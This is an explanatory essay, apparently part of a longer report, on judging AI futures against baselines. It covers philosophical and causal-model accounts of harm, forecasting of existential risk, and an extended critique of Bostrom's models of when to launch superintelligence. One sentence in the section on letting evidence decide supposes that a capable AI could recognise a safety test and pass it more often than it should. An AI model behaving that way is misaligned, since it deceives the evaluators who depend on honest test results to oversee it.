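The correct probability that humanity both survives and stays free is 34%, because the conditions that help it survive also make it less likely to stay free. Someone who asked one expert about survival and another about freedom might miss this link and multiply the averages, 0.75 × 0.55, to get 41%. Population and growth are similarly linked, as are growth and competitive pressure. Opinions about different risks were also linked in the tournament, where people who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risk.

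Forecasters should write down their reasons and what evidence would change their minds, especially here, because nobody can score a forecast about a world that never exists. The Institute has tried paying people partly for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. Such payments encourage careful work, but participants can predict each other's answers perfectly and still be wrong about the future.

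### What a decade can check

Some of the inputs will be clearer by 2036, when demographers can see whether fertility has recovered and arms-control experts can count nuclear warheads. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, all of which matter for survival without AI. But the outcomes will come from a world with AI, so they test a no-AI forecast best where AI has had little influence. That may be true of birth rates over the next few years, but it probably won't be true of the speed of scientific research.

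Forecasters can also look for the short-term questions that divide them most. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Both groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their beliefs the most. Experts could do the same for pandemics, population decline or the survival of democracy.

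Surviving the next decade would be almost no evidence about which risk estimate is more accurate. Humanity has a 99.2% chance of surviving the decade if the risk is 7.4% a century, and a 99.9% chance if it is 0.8% a century. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be less than 1% more likely under the lower estimate, although the two estimates imply very different chances of surviving a thousand years.

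## Cases in which each criterion misleads

Philosophers who study harm have collected cases in which comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened seems to give the wrong answer. Most involve one victim and one event, but similar cases arise for civilisations. The five cases below use invented scores and an absolute threshold of 50.

| Case | AI future | Baseline | Absolute criterion | Counterfactual criterion |
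|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-empted disaster: AI ruins a world that a war would have ruined anyway | 5 | 5 | Fail | Pass (0) |
| Overdetermination: five laboratories release systems, any one of which would have ruined the world | 20 | 20 if one laboratory holds back | Fail | Pass (0) |
| Low bar: a bleak AI future replaces a bleaker one | 30 | 10 | Fail | Pass (+20) |
| Squandered opportunity: a pleasant AI future replaces a much better one | 60 | 95 | Pass | Fail (−35) |
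| Outside cause: an asteroid spoils a future that AI had improved | 30 | 20 | Fail | Pass (+10) |

### A disaster that was coming anyway

The counterfactual criterion resembles a leading theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, as Hanna states it in *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur.

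Ben Bradley objects to the counterfactual account of harm with a case in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that it didn't harm him. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can. Bradley thinks the problem is so serious that moral theory should give up the notion of harm, which he calls a "Frankensteinian jumble" (quoted in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*).

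In the first case in the table, AI wrecks civilisation, but a war would have done equal damage without AI. This future passes the counterfactual test because it is no worse than the alternative. The absolute criterion judges it bad, which is the more natural verdict.

A defender of the comparison can reply that the zero is correct but means only that, if the war was certain, humanity would have gained nothing by avoiding AI. It doesn't mean that AI did no damage or that its developers did nothing wrong. The developers could not have known that war was certain. If the chance of war was 30%, with war leading to a world worth 5 and peace to a world worth 80, the baseline's expected value was 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 80 = 57.5. Releasing a system that they knew would ruin the world therefore lowered the expected value by 52.5 points. The comparison gives zero only in hindsight, and only if someone can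 show that the war would have happened.

### Five laboratories that each make no difference

In the second case, all five laboratories release their systems in the same month, and the world falls from 80 points to 20. If one laboratory had held back, the other four releases would still have lowered the world to 20. Each laboratory can truthfully claim that its own release made no difference, although together the releases lowered the world by 60 points.

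The no-AI baseline gives the correct result here because it removes all five releases at once. The error comes from testing one laboratory at a time, as a laboratory does when it argues that a rival would build the same system anyway.

Derek Parfit suggested that several events can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. Neil Feit developed the idea by looking for the smallest group of events without which the victim would have been better off. Here the group contains all five releases. If it took three releases to ruin the world, preventing any three of the five would have saved it. There are ten such groups, and each laboratory's release belongs to six of them, so the test doesn't identify a single responsible group. In the Batman case, the smallest group oddly includes both the heart attack and the cannonball, even though the cannonball hit a man who was already dead.

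Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that it is a mistake to evaluate every act by the same criterion. He holds that a situation raises particular questions, and that only some acts are relevant alternatives for answering them. On this approach, one could judge a laboratory deciding alone by its own options, and an industry deciding whether to sign an agreement by what all its members could do together. The laboratory may then fairly answer that a rival would build the system anyway, but the industry cannot defend its joint decision that way.

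### Bleak, but better than the alternative

In the third case, AI has prevented a terrible war, but people live under constant surveillance. They might say that AI has harmed them even though the alternative would have been worse, and non-comparative accounts of harm support this claim.

Elizabeth Harman holds that one harms people by causing them pain, disease, disability, death or certain other bad conditions. Seana Shiffrin likewise rejects comparisons with how a person would otherwise have fared or how they fared before. In her example, a rich man drops gold from an aeroplane onto islanders whose permission he cannot ask. One piece breaks a man's arm, and Shiffrin thinks the rich man has harmed him even though the gold makes him much better off overall. These accounts also plausibly imply that the heart attack harmed Batman, because it killed him whatever the cannonball would have done.

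Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that people can be harmed without ending up in a bad condition. A thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings harms the victim, even though the victim is still rich. They also argue that saying an act "caused" a bad condition involves an implicit comparison, because formal methods for identifying causes rely on counterfactuals.

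A comparison can also excuse too much. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same causal structure:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob before Eve, a better thief, can steal $2. Once somebody has robbed Bob, Eve can't.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death.

In both cases Alice does something bad to Bob and prevents something worse, but most people would say that she harms him only when she steals from him. Richens and colleagues attribute the difference to her reason for acting. She shoots Bob in order to prevent the torture, but when she steals from him, preventing Eve's theft is a side effect. A developer who builds a dangerous system before a less careful rival can will claim to be like Alice in the shooting case. Critics who think the developer mainly wants the profits will compare it to Alice in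 the theft case.

The counterfactual comparison is a fair way to judge the bleak future if 10 and 30 were the only possible outcomes. The future's failure to meet the absolute criterion is a reason to check whether other outcomes were possible.

### Pleasant, but worse than the alternative

The fourth case resembles the lottery theft. People have a future worth 60 but would have had one worth 95 without AI. Their future passes the absolute criterion, and it would also pass a non-comparative account if nobody's condition were bad.

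Failing to provide a benefit can easily look like causing harm. Suppose the no-AI future was worth 50, AI has raised it to 60, and better-designed AI would have raised it to 95. The developers have then failed to provide a further benefit. Bradley's other main objection to the counterfactual comparative account is that it distinguishes poorly between harming and failing to benefit. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed, Bob is worse off than he would have been, so the account implies that she has harmed him. The no-AI baseline avoids this mistake because it contains no better-designed AI. A baseline of "the best AI that developers could have built" would reintroduce it.

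It is also hard to say who has lost the missing 35 points. Parfit raised this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a community that uses up its resources, which raises living standards for a few generations and lowers them afterwards. This policy also changes who marries whom and when they have children, so the people who later live with the shortage would never have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off, although it seems a bad choice. This is called the non-identity problem, and Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* includes it among five objections to the account.

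Advanced AI would thoroughly change who is born. Suppose that in 2300 there are 10 billion people either way, with an average wellbeing of 6 in the AI world and 9 in the no-AI world. Hardly anyone would exist in both, so almost nobody in the AI world could say they would have been better off without AI. On a person-affecting view that counts only losses to particular people, the 3-point difference in average wellbeing would therefore not count against the AI world, apart from losses to people already alive when the two histories diverged.

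An impersonal value function counts the whole loss, and is the simplest reply when both worlds have the same number of people. When the numbers differ, an evaluator also has to decide whether a larger population with lower average wellbeing can be better. Non-comparative accounts help only if the people of 2300 are in a bad condition, such as disease or constant pain, so they cannot explain what is wrong with creating contented people in place of happier ones.

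### An asteroid

In the fifth case, AI brings a century of better health and greater wealth, and then an asteroid destroys most of it. The future scores 30 and fails the absolute test. This result is a fair description of how things turned out but a wrong judgment of AI, because AI made things better and did not cause the asteroid impact.

The counterfactual criterion gives the right answer if the evaluator builds the baseline correctly. An asteroid would hit Earth whether or not anyone built AI, so the correct no-AI baseline includes the impact and scores 20. If somebody had forecast a baseline of 70 before astronomers found the asteroid and never revised it, the AI future, which scores 30, would appear 40 points worse than the no-AI world when it is actually 10 points better. Forecasts fixed in advance caused similar errors in the forest carbon projects when government policy changed.

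Few outside causes are wholly independent of AI. In the no-AI world, the engineers who built data centres might instead have built telescopes and a way to deflect asteroids. If they would have succeeded, the no-AI world avoids the impact and scores 70, and AI is partly responsible for the loss. Wars and pandemics need even more care, since competition over AI could help start a war. The evaluator has to ask whether each outside event would have happened without AI and whether people would have been equally well prepared for it.

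### Harm in causal models

Machines that make decisions about people need an explicit definition of harm, and two groups published formal definitions in 2022. Both use causal networks like Pearl's and assign a utility to the affected person's outcome.

Richens and colleagues compare what the agent did with a default action. Let y be the actual outcome and U(y) its utility, and let P(y*) be the probability, given everything that happened, that the default action would have led to outcome y*. If utility depends only on the outcome:

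harm = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)), summed over every outcome y*

If the outcome has utility 2, and the default would have given 5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, the harm is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2. The possible gain of 1 counts separately as benefit.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, d, instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

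1. The outcome's utility is below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test this, one changes the action and may hold other variables at the values they actually took.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not really have led to anything worse.

Richens and colleagues describe a robbery that shows how both definitions handle pre-emption. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob's utility is 1 if he has the clubs and 0 if he doesn't.

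| Step | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the default | Alice does not rob Bob | Utility of 1, since Bob should have his clubs |
| Compare | Eve robs him instead, so the total harm is 0 | The outcome, 0, is below 1 |
| Set Eve aside | Ignore Alice's effect on Eve: Bob keeps the clubs, so the direct harm is 1 − 0 = 1 | Hold Eve at "does not rob": Bob keeps the clubs, so Alice caused the loss |
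| Verdict | Direct harm, but no total harm | Harm, and strict harm, since Eve's theft would have left Bob no worse off than Alice's did |

The robbery example becomes the case of the pre-empted disaster if Alice is replaced with an AI system and Eve with a war. Both definitions let the modeller set the war aside, and so can count damage that V(F) − V(B) misses. What to set aside is a matter of judgement, and each group criticises how the other handles it.

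Beckers and colleagues point out that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent who takes that action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the drug did harm means to compare it with no treatment. The choice of default matters for AI because a laboratory might propose normal industry practice as the default, and would then be judged to have done no harm whenever it did what its competitors did.

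Richens and colleagues describe a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. The soldier would have died either way, but if one imagines a rescue while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, he lives. The officer has therefore harmed him by the definition of Beckers and colleagues. By the same reasoning, a government that refused to launch an AI system to stop a war would have done harm, even if the system would have caused an equally bad disaster.

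Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm still suits the low-bar case well because it combines both criteria. Its default utility works like the absolute threshold, and its other conditions are comparative. They apply it to a self-driving car that steers its driver, Bob, into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. With a default of 1, the self-driving car has harmed him, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved to safety. If he is right about his driving, a third option was available and the harm was strict.

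The same analysis applies to the bleak AI future if the default is 50. AI may have harmed people by giving them 30, but it did not strictly harm them if the only alternative was a war worth 10. If a ten-year delay would have led to a future worth 75, launching at once strictly harmed them. The squandered opportunity is not harmful under this default, because its value of 60 is above 50. It becomes harmful if the default is raised to 95, so the definition needs an argument for one default over another.

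### Losses hidden by a good total

Two futures can beat the baseline by the same amount but treat people very differently. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients and two treatments that each raise survival to 80%. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

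| | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Net gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

V(F) − V(B) corresponds to the last column. To give weight to the 10% who would have lived without treatment, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm again, multiplied by a number λ set by how much one wants to avoid it. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Designers can also set a limit on harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers systems that advise human experts. Such a system can do harm only in cases that the expert would have judged correctly alone, and the method keeps the average harm below a level that the user chooses.

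In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue against judging treatments by the chance that a patient is worse off. They invent three options for tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
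| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't produce such a cycle and here show no difference between the options.

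Rules that count how many people are worse off, but ignore by how much, can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines both the share of people an action harms and the size of their losses. The counterfactual criterion cannot produce a circular ranking, because it compares scores. An evaluator could produce one by instead ranking AI policies by the chance that each would leave the world worse off than another.

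Sawant and Stensrud also show that even a perfect trial cannot reveal exactly how many patients a treatment harms, since nobody observes the same patient under two treatments. In their first comparison, the share who benefit could be anywhere from half to two-thirds. Likewise, someone who knew how wellbeing was distributed in both the AI future and the baseline would still not know how many people the change had made worse off.

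### What humanity was entitled to reach

A baseline can depend on what someone is entitled to, which is a moral question. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, but she does harm him if she is a shop clerk and keeps clubs he has already paid for. Perhaps people should compare an AI future with what humanity was entitled to reach rather than with what it would otherwise have reached.

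Thomas Pogge makes a comparison of this kind when he asks whether affluent countries harm the global poor. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge considers four baselines:

- the condition of people in the past;
- a state of nature without the present institutions;
- a history without European conquest;
- the condition people would be in if the global order were just.

He chooses the last, using a minimal standard of justice on which institutions must fulfil human rights as far as reasonably possible. He thinks the poor could have secure access to basic necessities if they received an extra 1% of what the world produces.

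Pogge argues that improvement over the past is no defence against a complaint of injustice. Suppose that by 1845 the proportion of Americans held as slaves had been falling, and that slaves were eating better and suffering less brutality. None of this would have weakened their claim to be free. The same reasoning applies to a future in which a small group controls all advanced AI and everyone else is richer than in 2026 but has no political power. People could still have a serious complaint even if that future were better than both today's world and the no-AI baseline.

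Robert Nozick used a much less demanding baseline in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). John Locke had held that people may take unowned resources if they leave "enough and as good" for others. In Nozick's version, taking ownership is acceptable if it leaves nobody worse off than they would be if everyone could still use the resource freely. Suppose an AI company claims the minerals of the asteroid belt. Other people would have 10 units each if nobody owned the minerals, 12 under the company's ownership, and 30 if humanity owned them jointly. Nozick's test allows the claim because 12 is more than 10. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that such a test arbitrarily ignores other arrangements, such as joint ownership.

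An entitlement baseline helps with several of the test cases. Humanity was entitled not to have its world ruined by AI or war, so the AI future in the pre-empted disaster case does not count as good. Nor does a bleak AI future become acceptable because the alternative was also bleak, if people had a right to something better than both. But applying this baseline requires specifying what humanity was entitled to, and a criticism of Pogge shows how difficult that is.

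In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, Patten defines a just baseline in two ways, one of which is by fair procedures, such as trade rules that don't favour rich countries. In an invented example, 18 million people a year die of poverty under the actual rules and 2 million would die under fair ones, so the actual rules cause 16 million deaths a year. Patten doesn't find such a large difference credible, because governments in poor countries can still fail their citizens when international rules are fair. On this definition, the affluent do not harm the many people who would remain poor under fair rules.

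The other way is to define the baseline by results, as one in which nobody avoidably falls below a minimum. Ending harm would then end avoidable poverty by definition. But Pogge wanted to rely only on the widely accepted duty not to harm others, and Patten argues that this baseline assumes something much more demanding. He also warns that the reasoning is circular if what justice requires depends partly on who caused the poverty, and judging who caused it depends on what justice requires.

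For AI, the baseline depends on what humanity was entitled to. If it was entitled to a fair procedure, the baseline might be the future that would have followed if the public had decided how to develop AI and no company had raced ahead. This baseline is still counterfactual, and it is harder to estimate than the no-AI baseline because it also requires predicting what the public would have chosen. If humanity was entitled to a result, such as health and political freedom for everyone, the baseline is an absolute threshold backed by a moral argument.

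What people are entitled to is a poor substitute for what they would have reached without AI when judging what AI has changed or choosing a policy. If people are entitled to 80 and the available policies can reach only 30 or 10, both policies fall short of the entitlement, although the first is clearly better. Entitlement works better for deciding who has a complaint and what others owe them. Suppose an AI future is worth 60, humanity would have reached 40 without AI, and people were entitled to 80. AI has made the future 20 points better, but people are still 20 points short of what they were owed. Whether AI's developers owe them those 20 points depends on who was responsible for providing them.

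## From scores to a verdict

People can often choose between possible futures without knowing the baseline. Suppose one policy leads to a future worth 60 and another to a future worth 50. The first is 10 points better whatever the baseline is, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change the gap between them. The baseline only affects whether the futures count as good or bad. Both would be good if humanity would have reached 40 without advanced AI, and bad if it would have reached 80.

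The same holds when the baseline is uncertain. A policy's average advantage over the baseline is its own average score minus the baseline's average score, and the baseline's average is the same for every policy. A government choosing between two ways of regulating AI can therefore leave the no-AI world out of its calculation. It needs to consider that world only if never building advanced AI is one of the options, and then it can rank that world like any other future.

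The label does affect the decision if a rule refers to it. If a law permits only policies that pass the counterfactual test, a baseline of 80 excludes both policies in the example. If the world worth 80 can no longer be achieved, the law leaves the government with no permitted option, even though 60 is still better than 50.

### When a baseline changes the ranking

Dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it can reverse the ranking. In the next example, two states of the world are equally likely. Without AI, humanity would do very badly in one and very well in the other.

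| | Poor state | Rich state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |
| Option A | 3 | 90 | 46.5 |
| Option B | 1 | 110 | 55.5 |
| Option A ÷ baseline | 3 | 0.9 | 1.95 |
| Option B ÷ baseline | 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

Option B has the higher average score, and subtracting the baseline leaves it 9 points ahead. Option A has the higher average ratio because it triples the value of the poor state, but this adds only 2 points, while its 10% loss in the rich state removes 10. Dividing each option's average score by the baseline average keeps the correct order, since both are divided by 50.5. Anyone who claims that AI will make the future "twice as good" on average should therefore say whether they divided before or after averaging.

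Counting only losses can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the baseline is a certain 50. One policy leads to 40 or 100 with equal probability, and another leads to 50. The first policy averages 70, but its expected loss against the baseline is 5 points, while the second has no expected loss. A rule that minimises losses therefore picks the second. Truncated impact measures count this way, which suits a robot that should avoid moving the furniture, but when applied to a civilisation the rule gives no credit for the chance of gaining 50 points.

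A third error is to compare each option with a different baseline. Suppose a developer's plan to launch now would lead to a future worth 60, and the developer compares it with a world without AI, worth 40. Launching later would lead to a future worth 75, but its supporters compare it with a well-managed ban, worth 70. Launching now is 20 points above its baseline and launching later is only 5 above its own, even though launching later leads to the better future.

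### Launching now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts numbers on each step of a counterfactual judgement, so a reader can change the baseline and see whether the verdict changes. His simplest model compares 40 more years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 with it, and puts the acceptable risk at about 97%. The first figure is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. The second assumes that medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year.

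The general formula allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk x satisfies:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. At equal quality the formula gives the 97% limit again, and if life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. Quality affects the limit much more when the gain in lifespan is small. If a successful launch raises life expectancy to only 60 years, making life twice as good raises the limit from 33% to 67%, and making it ten times as good raises it to 93%.

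The limit also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence.

| Remaining life without superintelligence | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 97% |
| 200 years | 86% |
| 700 years | 50% |
| 1,400 years | 0% |

These limits assume equal quality of life and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch. The AI system is the same in every row. Someone who expects ordinary medicine to slow ageing soon should accept far less risk than someone who does not, even if they agree on how dangerous the system is.

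The variable x is the probability that everyone dies. Bostrom thinks some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the limits above. But the formula also makes death the worst possible result. If failure instead kept everyone alive for 1,400 years, with each year as bad as a year after success would be good, launching would have to satisfy (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40, and the limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

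### Launching now or in ten years

The same model can compare launching now with a delay. If people wait T years and the risk has then fallen to p, their life expectancy is:

(1 − e^(−m₀T)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − p) × 1,400

The first term is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the share who survive the wait, multiplied by the chance of success and by the years that success brings.

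Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk, which gives a life expectancy of 700 years. With a ten-year delay and a death rate of 2.5% a year, people live an average of 8.8 years during the wait, and 78% survive it. If p is the risk after the delay, waiting is better when 8.8 + 0.78 × 1,400 × (1 − p) > 700, which requires p to be below about 37%. To get there, safety research would have to reduce the risk by just over 3% of its remaining level each year. Launching today is therefore much better than the no-AI baseline, where the limit is 97%, but worse than a ten-year delay that lowers the risk to, say, 30%.

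This calculation assumes a constant death rate, no preference for earlier years over later ones, equal quality of life before and after the launch, and the same 1,400 years whenever a launch succeeds. It also counts only people alive today.

The model's most doubtful assumption is its annual death rate of 2.5%. The actual rate is about a third of that, since 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of a population of 8 billion. The model uses 2.5% because a constant rate must be that high to give an average remaining life of 40 years. But real deaths cluster in old age, so far fewer of today's people will die in the next decade than the model implies. At 0.8% a year, waiting ten years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 50% to below about 47%. The true threshold is slightly lower because today's population will age during the wait, but the model clearly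 overstates the harm of a short delay.

### How long to wait

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it to 45%, which adds 70 years of life expectancy (5% of 1,400 years). Meanwhile, 2.5% of people die who would each have had an expected 700 years, an average loss of 17.5 years per person, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is 10%, waiting a year adds only 14 years and loses 31.5, so it is better to launch now.

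The best moment comes when the gain and the cost are equal. If r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, that happens when:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

At 10% progress a year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives a risk of about 19%. People who start below that risk should launch at once, and people who start above it should wait until the risk falls to that level. The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls far enough, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

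Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. The first discounts future years by 3% a year. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good. The third, diminishing returns, makes an extra decade worth less to someone who already expects a very long life. The table gives the best delay if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
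|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With discounting and better lives | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With discounting, better lives and diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At an initial risk of 5%, the best delay is zero in all four versions. Better lives after launch shorten the best delay, but only up to a point. With discounting and 10% progress, launching immediately is never best at an initial risk above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because a better life also makes it more important that the launch succeeds.

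Discounting the future can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. If a year after the launch is no better than a year before it, people who care less about the distant future have less reason to risk their next few decades. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting makes them want it sooner.

Bostrom concludes that the refinements move the results in predictable directions without overturning the basic pattern. The table supports him at 10% progress, but some other results are far less stable. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes only 1% of it a year, the best delay is zero in the basic model and 29 years with discounting. (At the same rate of progress, his table gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95%, where his formula gives about 31.)

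The assumed death rate has a large effect here too. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% progress, the basic model gives a delay of eight months. If people died at 0.8% a year, the same formula would give about 11 years.

"Best" also has a narrow meaning. In the last row of the table, people launch when the remaining chance that everyone dies is 18% to 21%. They stop waiting because further delay would lose them more expected life than it would save, even though the risk is still enormous by the standards of any other technology.

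### A pause after AGI exists

Because Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI becomes available, his next model divides the time after that point into phases. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on. In the first 1.3 years, it falls by nearly half, for example from 50% to 26%.

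The death rate may also change around that time, because near-AGI systems could bring new weapons or new medicines. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, since clinical trials and distribution would delay the benefits of a medical breakthrough. The next table gives the best pause once AGI is available, in a scenario where it arrives in five years and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then.

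| Death rate during the pause | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Stays at 2.5% a year | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Falls to 0.07% a year | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |
| Falls to 0.07% a year, with discounting at 1.5% instead of 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years |

A medical breakthrough that people can foresee lengthens the best pause even before it arrives. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. Bostrom gives no probability that this will happen, so in his main results he treats a poor baseline as the standard case and a better one as a variation.

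Many of the pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed safety progress would slow down. The preference for a short pause therefore comes partly from his assumptions. If the period of rapid progress lasted five years instead of 1.3, the best pause would tend to be longer.

He also lets the decision-maker speed up the work before AGI. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than the default date. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, the only downside of hurrying is losing the safety research that people would have done in the meantime. The model leaves out the possibility that hurrying makes developers more careless or provokes a race, either of which would weaken the case for speed.

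### Letting the evidence decide

A fixed delay doesn't change with what people learn while they wait. In his last model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI system is. Its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. A system with risk r fails a safety test with probability r. If researchers could test it straight away, one pass would lower the average risk to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%.

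In the model, researchers run another test each time safety work has removed a further fifth of the risk. This produces a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing, instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after AGI becomes available and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises by about 3% in both scenarios.

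The tests have this value only if somebody acts on the results, so a developer that has already decided to launch gains nothing from a failed test. The model also assumes that a dangerous system fails as often as it should, but a capable system that could recognise a test might fail less often.

### What the life-expectancy comparison leaves out

The calculation takes a person-affecting view, so its largest omission is future generations. On an impersonal view, a civilisation that could last a million years loses about 0.001% of its future by waiting ten years. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by even 0.001 percentage points, as long as other dangers do not increase in the meantime.

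Other dangers do limit how long waiting is worthwhile. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of waiting, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to gamble on a risk of a few percent. Bostrom summarises Binder's rule as saying that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Bostrom's own model has nearly the same structure, except that the harm from waiting is that individuals die, rather than that humanity may die out.

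Suppose that safety work removes 10% of the AI risk each year, and that other causes carry the 7.4% risk per century calculated earlier from Ord's figures. Under Binder's rule, humanity would then launch once the AI risk had fallen to about 0.7%. If the risk started at 20%, the wait would be about 31 years, compared with eight months in the basic life-expectancy model. If safety work removed only 1% of the risk each year, humanity would launch at about 7%. Binder also worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because people who value only their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, and might use the extra safety to launch sooner.

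Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the omission especially troubling because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. He sees the statement that the analysis covers only one moral view as a kind of deniability clause that lets an author publish reckless-sounding results and then disown them. He thinks researchers are responsible for which question they choose to answer first, particularly when the answer to the postponed question might come too late.

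Two of his other objections would apply even if future generations did not matter. One is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and most would refuse outright to accept a large chance of human extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. The other is that building superintelligence, unlike choosing risky surgery for oneself, gambles with other people's lives and so requires their consent. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would be too much, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds it.

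Bostrom states in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In replies to critics, he says the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such risks are acceptable. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He responds to the objection about consent by saying that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs.

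These replies defend the mathematics well. But the paper's opening comparison with surgery and its closing advice on when to move quickly read like conclusions about what humanity should do, and such conclusions need support from the moral considerations that the models leave out. A better estimate of life expectancy cannot establish consent, for example, because consent concerns who may impose a risk, not how good the result would be.

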